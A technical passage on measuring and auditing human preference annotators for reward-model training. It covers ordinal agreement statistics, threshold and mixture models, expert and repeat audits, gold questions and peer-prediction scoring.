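Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to a whole dataset. It compares the average distance between labels of the same pair with the average distance between any two labels in the dataset. It allows any number of annotators per pair and tolerates missing labels, so it suits projects where annotators rarely label the same pairs. In the table, alpha treats the reference as a second annotator. T gets 0.07 instead of 0 because alpha pools T's 2s with the reference labels. An ordinal version measures the distance between two grades by how many labels fall between them, so a step across a rarely used grade adds little distance.

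### A hidden strength and personal cut points

Kappa still can't explain why an annotator scores badly. C has a habit, and someone else with the same kappa might be careless. A threshold model tries to tell them apart by describing how a grade comes about. Each pair has a hidden strength s, positive if B is better. The annotator perceives s plus random noise and compares the result with four cut points. A value below the lowest cut point becomes a 0, one between the lowest and the next becomes a 1, and so on. If the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, then

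P(grade k or lower) = Φ((b_k − s)/σ),

where b_k is the cut point just above grade k and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The next table shows the grades three annotators would give a pair with s = 1.5. All three have inner cut points at −0.5 and 0.5.

| Annotator | Outer cut points | σ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | ±1.5 | 1 | 0% | 2% | 14% | 34% | 50% |
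| Avoids extremes | ±3 | 1 | 0% | 2% | 14% | 77% | 7% |
| Careless | ±1.5 | 3 | 16% | 9% | 12% | 13% | 50% |

Avoiding extremes turns 4s into 3s but leaves the share of labels on the wrong side at 2%, while carelessness raises that share to 25%. Over many pairs, these patterns let the model estimate the cut points and the noise (σ) separately. The model can't identify the source of the noise, so an annotator with unusual tastes will also get a large σ.

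The meaning of the cut points depends on the task. *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment*, a 2024 paper on ratings of single items, includes a bias term for workers who always overestimate or underestimate. In a comparison, generosity towards both responses cancels out, and an annotator whose cut points are all shifted in the same direction is favouring one side of the screen. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) notes that effects that add up on the hidden scale multiply the odds. With logistic noise, a bias that doubles the odds of choosing B raises the probability of that choice from 50% to 67% on an evenly split pair, but only from 90% to 95% on a clearer one, so side bias will show up mainly on close pairs.

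The model has five parameters per annotator (four cut points and σ), or three if left and right are symmetric, but estimating them still takes considerable data. Suppose we knew every pair's hidden strength, and these strengths had a standard deviation of 1.5 on the table's scale, where a grade is 1 wide. The standard error of a symmetric annotator's outer cut points would then be at best about 0.24 with 30 labels and 0.13 with 100. Thirty labels would easily be enough to detect the habit in the table, which moved the outer cut points by 1.5, but a shift of half a grade would be only two standard errors. In practice, the strengths have to be estimated from a few other people's labels, so more labels are needed. The annotators must also share enough pairs to put their cut points on a common scale.

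The usual remedy for having few labels per annotator is to pull each annotator's estimates towards the group average, more strongly when there are fewer labels. If annotators' true cut points have a standard deviation of 0.5 and an estimate has a standard error of 0.25, the best compromise keeps 80% of that annotator's deviation from the average. With a standard error of 0.5, it keeps half. *PEBS* (2026) applies this kind of shrinkage to reward models trained on scores from 0 to 100, where some annotators compress the scale, some stretch it and some start from a different baseline. It argues that ignoring these habits fits the model to an average rater who may not exist. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), a dataset of mental health questions annotated by clinicians, uses a cruder method. Its Bradley–Terry model gives each annotator an offset and a slope but keeps the slope between 0.5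 and 2, so that most differences between annotators remain after the correction.

### A model with room for cheaters

The threshold model doesn't describe cheaters well, even if it treats them as very noisy annotators. As σ grows, the model's predicted labels approach half 0s and half 4s, but a cheater might click all five grades equally often. A cheater who always answers 2 fits the model only if their zone for ties is extremely wide.

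*Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2013) therefore models each label as coming either from the threshold process, with a probability that depends on the annotator, or from a random draw in which all grades are equally likely. Each annotator also has a noise level, and in some versions so does each item or group of items. The fitting procedure estimates how likely each label is to have come from the threshold process, then recalculates the hidden values, giving more weight to labels that probably came from that process and were given by precise annotators.

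The cut points, however, are the same for everyone, halfway between the grades. Lakshminarayanan and Teh rejected personal cut points because the hidden values would then have no fixed scale. Their model can distinguish random clicking from imprecision, but with shared cut points it can't detect a scale habit, so C would look imprecise.

They tested it on 40,340 ratings from 51 annotators, who judged on a five-point scale how relevant web pages were to search queries. In-house experts at Yandex, a search company, had rated the same pages. Measured against the expert ratings, the model's mean squared error was 0.653, compared with 0.699 for a plain average, 0.706 for Dawid–Skene and 0.866 for majority vote. A method that splits each grade into four yes/no questions ("above 1?", "above 2?" and so on) had an error of 0.914, worse than majority vote. The gain over a plain average is modest, and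 correlation with the experts was nearly the same (0.667 against 0.664). On a second dataset with three grades, the version without item difficulty did worse than the average (0.675 against 0.649). The error fell to 0.606 only when the model gave every item its own difficulty.

The advantage was clearer when they added spam. They simulated annotators who rated at random, adding up to nine of these ratings to the four or so real ones for each item, so that spam made up as much as 70% of the data. The average, the median and majority vote got much worse. Methods that estimate each annotator's quality held up better, and the mixture model did best. Removing either its spam component or its cut points made it worse.

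This test was favourable because the fake annotators behaved exactly as the spam component assumes, and each had about 790 ratings, as many as an average real annotator. HelpSteer3's annotators have 20 to 30 each. The real cheaters that Fleisig and colleagues examined also behaved differently from the fake ones. *GPM*, by Li, Ling and colleagues (2020), models careless annotators more flexibly. It gives each one their own distribution over the grades, so it can describe someone who always answers 2. It also replaces an item's single hidden value with a distribution over the grades, so that honest disagreement doesn't count as error. But on a five-point scale that distribution has four free parameters per item, and many projects collect no more than four labels per item.

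### How reward models learn from grades

A reward model can learn from grades if we turn each one into a probability. Liu and colleagues use values such as 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, which on the present scale are the chances that A is better for grades 0 to 4. If Z is this value and P is the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives to A, the loss for a label is

−Z log P − (1 − Z) log(1 − P).

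For a clear preference this is the ordinary loss, and for a tie it pulls the two rewards together.

The method requires the average of Z over the population of annotators to equal the preference probability p. The loss is linear in Z, so with unlimited data only this average matters, and every scale that meets the condition leads to the same rewards. When data is limited, finer scales help because the values vary less. For a pair with p = 0.8, binary choices have a variance of 0.16. On a three-point scale, annotators can meet the condition with 60% wins and 40% ties, which has a variance of 0.06. On the five-point scale, 80% "slightly better" and 20% "clearly better" gives a variance of 0.01.

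Real annotators may well violate this condition, which equates how strongly a person prefers a response with how many people prefer it. Suppose 80% of people prefer A, 20% prefer B, and everyone finds the difference slight. The average of Z is then 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65, and the fitted reward difference is 0.62 instead of 1.39. If everyone had said "clearly", the average would have been right. Annotators who avoid extreme grades therefore shrink the fitted reward differences. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the response. This makes the grades comparable, but annotators must then predict other people's preferences instead of stating their own, which they may not be good at.

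Their experiments don't test this, because no person graded anything. They took a strong reward model's probabilities as the truth and drew the grades at random so that the condition held exactly. They then trained small models on these labels and tested them on RewardBench, which measures whether a reward model ranks the better answer higher. A model based on Llama scored 76.7% with binary labels, 80.2% with three grades and 81.0% with five. One based on Gemma scored 82.4%, 85.8% and 85.8%. On data like the training set, the differences were under half a percentage point. In another experiment, they kept the number of training pairs fixed and varied the share that were ties. Llama's RewardBench score was 76.6% without ties and between 75.5% and 77.5% when a quarter to three quarters of the pairs were ties. Ties didn't hurt much, but their benefit outside the training distribution was inconsistent.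 Both models failed when every pair was a tie, because giving every response the same reward fits such data perfectly.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) learns what the grades mean from the data. It uses the threshold model with logistic noise, replaces the hidden strength with the reward difference, and fits the cut points and the reward model together. Earlier methods needed hand-picked numbers. Llama 2's developers, for example, tried requiring a reward lead of 3, 2, 1 or 0 depending on the grade. When the cut points are learned and the model already places every training label in the right interval, doubling all rewards and cut points always lowers the loss, so both can grow without limit. A penalty on large cut points prevents this. If people treat the left and right responses alike, the cut points must be symmetric, which leaves three to learn for HelpSteer's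 seven grades.

They trained three language models on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 and evaluated each on two benchmarks. The symmetric version beat the best of three hand-tuned methods in 7 of these 12 comparisons. On RewardBench, after training on HelpSteer2, Llama improved from 80.2% to 84.3%, while Zephyr scored 76.8%, below the best hand-tuned method's 80.7%. All runs used one random seed, so it's hard to know how much of this is luck.

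The clearest gain was in predicting the grades themselves. On 448 held-out pairs from HelpSteer2, the model predicted the exact grade for 29.7% and came within one grade for 72.5%. Fitting cut points to an already trained reward model got at most 16.1% exactly right and 48.7% within one grade. But the model got 60.2% exactly right on its training data, so its exact-grade accuracy was only about half as high on new pairs.

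Afsharrad and colleagues also claim that the learned cut points absorb systematic errors in how people use the scale. Their test moved each label up or down one grade with equal probability. This adds random noise with almost no overall direction, whereas a scale habit shifts an annotator's labels consistently. Even with every label moved, the RewardBench score stayed at 84.6%, which suggests that small random errors in strength do little harm. The test provides little evidence about habits. Because all annotators share one set of cut points, the model can absorb only the habits they have in common. The HelpSteer3 vendors, whose labels bunched at different grades, would each need at least one set of their own.

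### Do the grades measure strength or habit?

Weighted kappa is a poor guide to whether an annotator's grades record strength of preference. Annotator C had the highest quadratic kappa of the three, yet every label C gave was one step from the middle, so a binary form would have collected the same information. D had a much lower kappa but matched the reference strength on all five pairs, and disagreed with the reference only about which response won the last pair.

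The effect is just as large on real scales. If two annotators using HelpSteer3's grades from −3 to 3 always agreed on the winner but each chose a strength of 1, 2 or 3 at random, their quadratic kappa would be 0.86. Wang and colleagues reported a weighted kappa of 0.89 for that dataset, so if they used quadratic weights, their annotators could have reached that figure with very little agreement about strength. A project should therefore report agreement on direction first, then compute a separate kappa for strength on the pairs where annotators chose the same winner.

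*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) found that in HelpSteer3, a stronger grade from one annotator makes it more likely that another chose the same response. This may mean that the grades reflect strength of preference, although the analysis doesn't show that they are equally spaced. But the dataset's filter would produce this pattern by itself. It leaves no pair with labels more than two points apart, so a vote for the other response can appear beside a grade of 1 but never beside a 2 or 3.

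Repeated judgements avoid that problem, but the available sample is small. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports that "much better" choices were more consistent than "slightly better" ones, based on 46 and 29 repeated comparisons respectively. The difference is only about 1.4 times its standard error. The team still tested its models only on the "much better" comparisons, a cautious choice that excludes the closest cases.

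If the main worry is that annotators use the scale differently, a reward model can be trained to compare strengths only within each person's labels. *ResponseRank* sorts each annotator's comparisons from strongest to weakest and trains the model to reproduce that order, along with the winners. Only the order counts, so an annotator who rarely says "clearly" doesn't skew the training. In simulations where response time indicated strength and annotators worked at different speeds, the method matched a plain Bradley–Terry model while using 61% to 83% as much data. On MultiPref, ranking comparisons by how much annotators agreed improved results by 3.0 points. Agreement can be measured from binary choices alone, so this result doesn't support collecting grades.

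To check that any gain came from the strength signal, the researchers also shuffled the response times in the simulations and trained again. A similar control would work well on real grades. A project can keep the direction of every label and shuffle the strengths among each annotator's own labels. This preserves each annotator's scale habits, because they still use each strength as often as before. If the retrained reward model predicts new choices just as well as the original, the strengths added nothing to the directions.

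## Auditing a single annotator

A project can check how carefully an annotator works by having an expert relabel some of their pairs, mixing in gold questions, or showing them the same pairs twice. Each audit gives an agreement rate, which the project uses to estimate the annotator's diligence (η), the share of pairs they judge with care. This estimate also requires knowing how often a fully careful annotator would agree, which is hard to determine for preference labels.

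### An expert relabels a sample

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues treat this audit as a statistical test. The auditor has an expert judge a random sample of the pairs the annotator labeled, then counts how often the two labels match. The expert shouldn't see the annotator's choices, because the calculation assumes the two labels are independent for a given pair. A reviewer who only approves or rejects existing labels will probably approve too many.

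Let p be the probability that a careful annotator prefers the first response, and pₑ the probability that the expert does. The expected agreement rate is

(1 + c̄η)/2,

where c̄ is the average of 4(p − ½)(pₑ − ½) over all pairs, or the average product of the two margins. If every pair is clear and the expert always sides with careful annotators, c̄ is 1. It shrinks when people are divided, when the expert is unsure, or when the expert's taste differs from theirs. Someone who flips coins agrees with the expert half the time, whatever c̄ is.

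If the project knows c̄, it can solve for η. Liu and colleagues prove that the best test based on these matches is then a cut-off on the agreement rate. But the project can learn only the product c̄η from the matches, so it needs a separate estimate of c̄. It could get one by having the expert relabel the work of people whose care nobody doubts. An annotator with unusual tastes would have a lower c̄ than those people, and the project would mistake the difference for carelessness.

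### How many labels the expert must check

Suppose we want to tell an annotator who is careful on every pair from one who is careful on 80% of them, with a 5% chance of error each way. If the two would agree with the expert at rates a₁ and a₀, the normal approximation gives the number of checks as

n = [1.645 (√(a₁(1 − a₁)) + √(a₀(1 − a₀))) / (a₁ − a₀)]².

If careful people split 70 to 30 on every pair and the expert is equally undecided, c̄ is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The fully careful annotator then agrees with the expert 58% of the time, and the other annotator agrees 56.4% of the time. Detecting that difference takes about 10,300 checks. If the split is 95 to 5, c̄ is 0.81, the agreement rates are 90.5% and 82.4%, and about 190 checks are enough.

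Much of the checking in the first case is needed because of the expert's own indecision. An expert who could always name the more popular response would need only about 1,500 checks, so it may help to ask experts what most people would prefer instead of what they prefer themselves. Using the majority vote of five careful experts would cut the number of pairs to about 3,500, but each pair would need five labels, for a total of 17,500.

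Liu and colleagues also calculated a lower limit on the sum of the two error rates for four datasets. The limit applies to any test, even one that uses the exact preference probability of every pair. On PKU, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, it fell to a reasonable level only after roughly 100 to 500 labels per annotator. On Skywork, where most preferences are clear, far fewer were enough. If each annotator produces 1,000 labels a week and the company audits weekly, experts would have to recheck a few hundred labels from each annotator every time. They point out that a company that can afford this could have the experts do the annotation, although it would then need a way to check the experts.

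The range of 100 to 500 labels is optimistic, because an actual test may need more labels than the limit. In the 70-to-30 example, the limit allows error rates of 5% each way after about 430 labels, but the best test that uses the popular response needs the 1,500 mentioned above.

The preference probabilities behind these figures are also approximate. For HelpSteer they come from people's ratings of single responses, and for UltraFeedback from GPT-4's ratings. For PKU and Skywork, Liu and colleagues used reward models and adjusted the models' probabilities to match how often the recorded labels favoured each response. Any careless labels in the data would make careful people look more divided than they are, and so make the audit look harder than it is.

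### Asking the same person twice

Liu and colleagues propose replacing the expert with the annotator. The project picks some pairs at random, shows each of them a second time among the ordinary work, and counts how often the two labels match. On pairs the annotator judges carelessly, the labels match half the time. On pairs judged with care, they match with probability 1 − δ/2, where δ allows for honest changes of mind. The expected match rate is

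(1 + (1 − δ)η)/2.

This is the formula for the expert audit with 1 − δ in place of c̄. Liu and colleagues show that the smallest achievable error in estimating η shrinks in proportion to 1/(c̄√n) for expert checks and 1/((1 − δ)√n) for repeats. Repeats therefore allow a smaller error whenever 1 − δ exceeds c̄, that is, when careful annotators agree with themselves more than with the expert.

With δ = 0.1, a careful annotator contradicts themselves on 5% of repeated pairs, and about 110 repeats are enough for the audit that required 190 or 10,300 expert checks. The last column of the table shows that coin flippers are much easier to detect.

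| Audit | Agreement if η = 1 | Agreement if η = 0.8 | Labels to tell η = 1 from 0.8 | Labels to tell η = 1 from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, people split 70 to 30 | 58% | 56.4% | 10,300 | 420 |
| Expert, people split 95 to 5 | 90.5% | 82.4% | 190 | 13 |
| Repeats, δ = 0.1 | 95% | 86% | 110 | 11 |

A hundred repeats add about a tenth to the work of someone who labels 1,000 pairs a week. That many are not feasible for annotators with 20 to 30 labels each, as in HelpSteer3, but eleven repeats would still detect pure guessing.

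Liu and colleagues compared the methods on two datasets and found that repeats did better over a wide range of sample sizes, especially on PKU, where most preferences are close. They compared the repeat audit's error rate with the theoretical limit for expert checks, which seems generous to the experts. The repeat results come from 10,000 simulated audits for each setting, with values of δ that Liu and colleagues chose, and nobody labelled anything twice. They argue that a committed annotator should be consistent over time, so δ should be small. In their later simulations of payment schemes, the standard value is 0.02, which means a careful person contradicts themselves on one pair in a hundred.

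### Do careful people repeat themselves?

A 70-to-30 split could mean that 70% of careful people always prefer the first response and 30% always prefer the second. Each of them would then give the same answer twice, so repeating pairs would work perfectly as a check. The split could also mean that everyone is torn and picks the first response with probability 0.7 each time they see the pair. A careful annotator would then repeat a label with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. They would agree with an equally torn expert at the same rate, so the audit would again need about 10,300 pairs.

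The advantage of repeats thus depends on how much of the disagreement comes from stable taste. The formula uses the same δ for every dataset, however close its pairs are, which is why the method looks so good on PKU. But if PKU's pairs are close because people can hardly tell the responses apart, δ should be much larger there.

The earlier sections described little human evidence, and it is discouraging. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants chose the same side again after three days in about 68% of 75 repeated comparisons. If they were fully careful, δ was about 0.64, and distinguishing η = 1 from η = 0.8 would take about 1,900 repeats. If δ was instead 0.1, they were careful on only 40% of pairs. The sample is small, and some second answers may have been the scale's middle option. Still, a project shouldn't assume a δ of 0.1 or less without measuring it, for example by giving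 repeats to staff it trusts.

The formula also assumes that an annotator is either careful both times they judge a pair or careless both times. If attention instead varies independently between the two judgements, a match is informative only when both were careful, and η² replaces η. An annotator who is careful 80% of the time would then match on 79% of repeats instead of 86%, which makes them easier to catch, but the original formula would underestimate their diligence as 0.64.

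Memory can make annotators look more consistent than they are when they judge the same pair twice. Someone who recognises a pair can repeat the earlier answer without thinking about it again, and even a random first choice will then look like a firm opinion. Spacing the repeats further apart reduces this effect, but it also gives people more time to genuinely change their minds.

### Swapping left and right

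Showing a pair again with the two responses swapped exposes anyone who always clicks on the left. The next table compares several kinds of annotator. Two labels match if they favour the same response or are both ties.

| Annotator | Matches, same order | Matches, swapped order |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, δ = 0.1 | 95% | 95% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% |
| Always clicks left | 100% | 0% |
| Always picks the longer response | 100% | 100% |
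| Always answers "tie" | 100% | 100% |

It helps to swap the order of the responses in only half of the repeats. If a project swaps all of them, a match rate of 50% could come from someone who chooses at random or from someone who automatically clicks left on half the pairs and judges the rest carefully. With both kinds of repeat, the difference between the two match rates measures how much position affects the annotator's choices. A careful reader who is torn between two responses may also lean towards the one they read first, so this effect should count against an annotator mainly on pairs where others see a clear difference.

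A repeat audit measures consistency, which an annotator can easily achieve without reading anything. An annotator who follows a rule that depends on the text still passes when the order of the two responses is swapped, and even scores higher than one who judges honestly. An annotator who copies a language model's verdicts also passes, provided the model gives the same verdict both times.

### Choosing gold questions

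Gold questions can catch some of these rules because they compare the annotator's answers with an outside answer. Preference data has few obvious gold questions, since an annotator may rightly disagree with the answer key. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) say that gold questions should have nearly certain answers and look like the ordinary work, so that annotators can't pick them out and make an effort only on those.

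Their method uses a reward model to find such questions. The model estimates the probability p̂ that the first response is better, and the certainty of a pair is 2|p̂ − ½|, which runs from 0 for an even split to 1 for a sure preference. The pairs with the highest certainty become gold questions, ideally after experts review them. Liu and colleagues recommend a few tens of questions, or up to a hundred, because annotators who work together can more easily identify a small set.

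A test of the method compared a reward model's choices with the labels in six preference datasets. On most of them, the model matched more than 90% of the labels among the most certain tenth of pairs, and a smaller share among the other pairs. Two other reward models showed the same pattern. Even with a 90% match rate, some answers in the key could be wrong, so a project shouldn't demand a perfect score. A careful annotator with a 95% chance of matching each answer will match all 20 answers in a set of gold questions only 36% of the time.

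They then tested gold questions on 90 annotators from Prolific, a site that recruits people for online studies. Each annotator chose the safer response in nine pairs, two of which were gold questions, and received a bonus for getting both right. For 45 annotators, the gold questions were ordinary pairs picked by the reward model. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added instruction, such as one telling them to select Response 1 to receive the bonus. Survey researchers often use instructions like this to test attention.

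| Type of gold question | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, gold passed | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, gold failed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pair | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Pair with an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu and colleagues conclude that ordinary pairs are better for distinguishing good annotators from bad ones. The result favors ordinary pairs, but with seven pairs per person, the difference between 11.1 and 7.0 has a standard error of roughly five points. The instructions may also have caused some honest annotators to fail. In one pair, annotators were instructed to select the response that explained how to make a former partner feel bad. Anyone who overlooked this instruction and picked the safer response, as the task otherwise required, failed the check.

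### What clear-cut questions fail to measure

The seven other pairs in the experiment were also clear-cut. Liu and colleagues used only pairs on which a reward model gave the originally preferred response a probability above 0.9, because they needed answers to measure accuracy against. Their results therefore show that people who do well on some easy questions do well on others. It is still untested whether the same people take care over close calls.

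How well clear questions reveal carelessness depends on how careless annotators behave. If they flip a coin, clear questions are ideal. An annotator with diligence η = 0.5 gets each one right 75% of the time. With an error-free answer key, 29 questions are enough to tell η = 0.8 from η = 1, since an annotator with η = 0.8 would get all 29 right less than 5% of the time. The two questions used in the experiment are too few to reveal much, because a coin flipper passes both 25% of the time and an annotator with η = 0.8 passes both 81% of the time.

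The golden-questions paper also describes a second kind of carelessness, in which an inattentive annotator notices only part of the difference between two responses. The Bradley–Terry formula then applies to the reward difference multiplied by an attention factor θ between 0 and 1. The gold questions in the experiment had model probabilities above 0.9999, so their reward differences were at least 9.2. An annotator with θ = 0.5 would still answer them correctly 99% of the time. On a pair with a reward difference of 2, the same annotator would pick the better response 73% of the time instead of 88%. The clearest questions are therefore the worst for detecting this kind of carelessness. The most informative are those that about 92% of careful people answer the same way, but telling θ = 0.8 from θ = 1 still takes about 500 of them.

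Skimming is probably more like this second kind than like coin flipping. An annotator can see in a few seconds that one response gives smuggling advice and the other refuses, but has to read carefully to compare two competent histories of the bed, an example Liu and colleagues give of an undecidable pair. An annotator who reads only as far as the first obvious difference, and guesses when there isn't one, could still answer every gold question correctly.

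The two requirements also conflict. The most certain pairs are by definition unlike the others, and if most pairs are close, an annotator can learn that the obvious ones are the test. Mixing in moderately clear questions would make the test harder to recognise, but careful people will miss some of these, so the project would have to score annotators on their overall accuracy. It would also need enough labels from trusted people to know what accuracy to expect.

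Using a reward model to choose the gold questions creates another weakness. An annotator who cheats by copying a similar model's answers will pass nearly all of them. If the reward model is most certain about pairs where the better response is also the longer one, an annotator who always picks the longer response will pass too. A project can guard against that second strategy by including gold questions whose correct answer is the shorter response.

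### Inferring care from which model wins

None of these audits suits chat services that occasionally show users two responses and ask which is better. Experts can't review that many different pairs, and the service can't plant gold questions or repeats because users bring their own prompts and needn't answer twice. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes a way to estimate how careful these users are from ordinary comparisons. The service gets each response from a different model, A or B, where A is usually better. Attentive users should choose A more often than B, while users who click at random will choose each about half the time, as long as the service shuffles the order.

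If careful users would prefer A in a share μ of comparisons, a user with diligence η chooses A with probability

½ + η(μ − ½).

This is the expert audit with an imaginary expert who always prefers model A, and with 2μ − 1 replacing c̄. The calculation uses only the number of times each user chose A, not the text of the prompts or responses. Like the Dawid–Skene method, it alternates between estimating each user's diligence and estimating how diligence varies among users. The service can drop the users who rank lowest.

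We can estimate only the product of diligence η and 2μ − 1 from an annotator's choices, so Cai and Li assume that μ is known and the same for everyone, and suggest that experts estimate it from a few tens of comparisons. With 50 comparisons and a true μ of 0.74, the standard error is about 0.06. Overestimating μ by that much would make a diligence of 0.8 look like 0.64. This error doesn't change how users rank, because it scales everyone's estimate by the same factor.

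Differences between users are a more serious problem. A user who asks easy questions that both models answer well might have a μ of 0.6 while the average is 0.74. This user would appear to have a diligence of 0.42 even if they paid perfect attention. Cai and Li suggest grouping users with similar prompts or adding the prompts to the statistical model.

They tested the method on simulated users, 400 in most experiments, with 50 comparisons each. When a simulated user paid attention, the choice went to the response with the higher score from a reward model, so two attentive users never disagreed about the same pair. Cai and Li then trained a language model directly on the choices and measured how often its answers beat those of the original model. Keeping the 80% of users who ranked highest helped when models A and B differed in quality:

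| Careful users prefer A (μ) | Win rate, all users | Win rate, estimated best 80% | Win rate, filtered by true diligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 74% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 50% | 59% | 59% | 67% |

At μ = 0.5 the method can't tell attentive users from careless ones, because both choose A half the time. A wider gap in quality between the two responses makes the users easier to tell apart. Distinguishing η = 0.8 from η = 1 takes about 950 comparisons at μ = 0.74, but about 60 at μ = 0.98. However, Cai and Li cite earlier work in which too large a gap hindered training, so the best pairs for auditing users may not be the best for training a model.

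Projects with paid annotators could run the same check at no extra cost if their pairs already come from models of different strength. But the simulation leaves out the annotators they should worry about most. An annotator who always picks the longer response will look diligent if the stronger model writes longer answers. Filtering on this score would also remove the labels of a careful annotator who prefers the weaker model's style, because the score would make them look careless.

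## Finding cheaters by comparing annotators

Expert checks, repeats and gold questions all require extra labels, and an annotator who copies a language model can pass most of these checks. If several people have labelled each item (a prompt with its two responses), the project can also look for cheaters in the data it already has by comparing the annotators with one another.

### How cheaters look in the data

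A cheater who clicks at random agrees with other annotators only as often as expected by chance. Narimanzadeh and colleagues found in simulations that scores built from comparisons are less affected by random clicking than majority votes on single items are.

Other cheaters follow a fixed habit, such as always clicking on the left, answering "tie" or picking the longer response. Picking by length does more harm than random clicking, because the reward model learns to score longer responses higher. Copying a language model's choices does even more harm, because the labels are coherent and often sensible but record the model's preferences, and annotators who copy the same model all shift the rewards in the same direction.

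Nobody knows how many annotators copy. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed answers that came from a language model. The share was 60% among those with over five years of experience, so some less experienced researchers may have missed such answers. The survey cites a 2023 estimate by Veselovsky and colleagues that 30% to 40% of crowdworkers used models to produce text.

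These figures concern written answers, and most of the signs of copying were in the writing. Of the 44 researchers, 64% mentioned a typical AI style, which a label from 0 to 4 can't have, and 32% mentioned close similarity between several people's answers. Unusual speed, which 64% also mentioned, can still be seen in preference data, but a fast annotator may be clicking at random instead of copying. Vendors do suspect annotators of cheating. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that the data company Scale AI left spreadsheets in public view that marked contractors as "high quality", "low quality" or "cheating". We can't tell from such a list how often the suspicion was right.

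### Why the project must store left and right

For most purposes, a project needs to know which response an annotator chose, not where it appeared on the screen. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper behind the voting site of that name, therefore codes each vote as 0 or 1 depending on which of the two models won. If the site shuffles the display order, someone who always clicks on the left chooses each model half the time, whatever the quality of its answers, and the coded votes look the same as those of someone who flips a coin. On a five-point scale, the answers of an annotator who always chooses "right slightly better" become a random mixture of 1s and 3s, which look like mild but unusual preferences.

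The habit is easy to find if the project stores the positions. An honest annotator with 30 shuffled items will click left about 15 times, and has about a 1 in 6,000 chance of clicking left 25 or more times. The project should also store the sequence of clicks, because an annotator who alternates between left and right will have a balanced total.

How the project shuffles the responses also matters. If everyone sees the same random order for a given item, two annotators who always click on the left will choose the same response on every item. In data that records the chosen response but not its position, they look like two people with identical, firm opinions. If the project draws a new order for each annotator, the two will match on only about half the items.

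### Correlated agreement

When one answer is common, an annotator can score high on plain agreement by always giving it. For *Chatbot Arena*, experts relabelled votes that compared GPT-4-Turbo's answers with those of two weaker models. Users agreed with the experts on 73% to 83% of the comparisons. But the experts gave GPT-4-Turbo a win rate of 83% to 89%, so an annotator who always chose GPT-4-Turbo would probably have agreed with them more often than the users did.

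Peer prediction, a family of methods that economists and computer scientists devised for setting payments, scores annotators by the statistical relation between their answers. For questions with two answers, Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed a simple scheme in 2013:

1. Take an item that two annotators have both labelled. If their labels match, add one point.
2. Take one other item from each annotator, making sure that the two items are different. If these labels match, subtract one point.
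3. Repeat this for many items and many partners, and average the results.

An annotator who always gives the same answer matches others as often on different items as on the same item, so the points cancel and the expected score is 0. The same is true of random clickers and anyone else whose labels are unrelated to the items.

An honest annotator's score depends on how much people agree. If careful people split 70 to 30 on every item, and each response is equally likely to be the popular one, two careful annotators match 58% of the time on the same item and 50% of the time on different items, so their score is 0.08. If one of them is careful on only half the items, the score falls to 0.04. An honest annotator with the opposite taste can score below zero. With 100 shared items and one partner, the standard error is about 0.07, so a useful score requires far more items or partners.

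With more than two answers, the project also has to decide what counts as a match. Labels of 3 and 4 on the same item are different, but both favour B. Correlated agreement, which Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, learns the answer from the data. For any two answers i and j, it calculates

Δ(i, j) = P(i, j) − P(i)P(j),

where P(i, j) is the probability that two annotators give these answers to the same item, and P(i)P(j) is the probability that they give them to different items. If the difference is positive, the two answers count as a match, both when adding points and when subtracting them.

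Exact matching works properly only if one annotator's answer makes every different answer from another annotator less likely. Shnayder and colleagues checked this condition on 325,523 peer grades from online courses. The condition held for about a third of the questions with three options and for none of those with more. Where neighbouring grades are positively correlated, annotators can raise their exact-matching scores by merging those grades, for instance by calling every slight preference a clear one.

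### What to do with ties

Learning the matches has its own difficulties. Suppose annotators can answer A, tie or B, and two annotators answer the same item with these probabilities:

| | A | Tie | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Tie | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.30 |

Each annotator answers A 42% of the time, B 42% and tie 16%. For A and A, Δ is 0.30 − 0.42 × 0.42 = 0.1236, so the answers count as a match. For A and B, Δ is −0.1264, so they count as a mismatch. But A and tie also count as a match, because Δ is 0.07 − 0.42 × 0.16 = 0.0028. Two ties count as a mismatch, because Δ is 0.02 − 0.16 × 0.16 = −0.0056. Two people who both call an item a tie would lose credit for agreeing.

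With 1,000 pairs of labels, the standard errors of these two small differences are about 0.006 and 0.004, so another sample could easily reverse either sign. The difference of 0.0028 would reach two standard errors only with about 17,000 pairs. Sampling error can also keep the score from distinguishing two answers. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) notes that correlated agreement strictly rewards honest answers if no two answers have the same set of matches. Suppose that in some sample, A and tie each match both A and tie. An annotator could then report every tie as A without changing their score. Averaging the mirrored cells to treat left and right alike prevents this particular problem.

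The wrong sign on a tiny difference changes the average score very little, but annotators who honestly use ties are at a disadvantage even when all the signs are right. In this example, an answer of A or B earns 0.30 points on average, and a tie earns 0.035. A tie does little to predict what others will answer, so annotators will rank lower if they receive many close items or are more willing to call two responses equally good.

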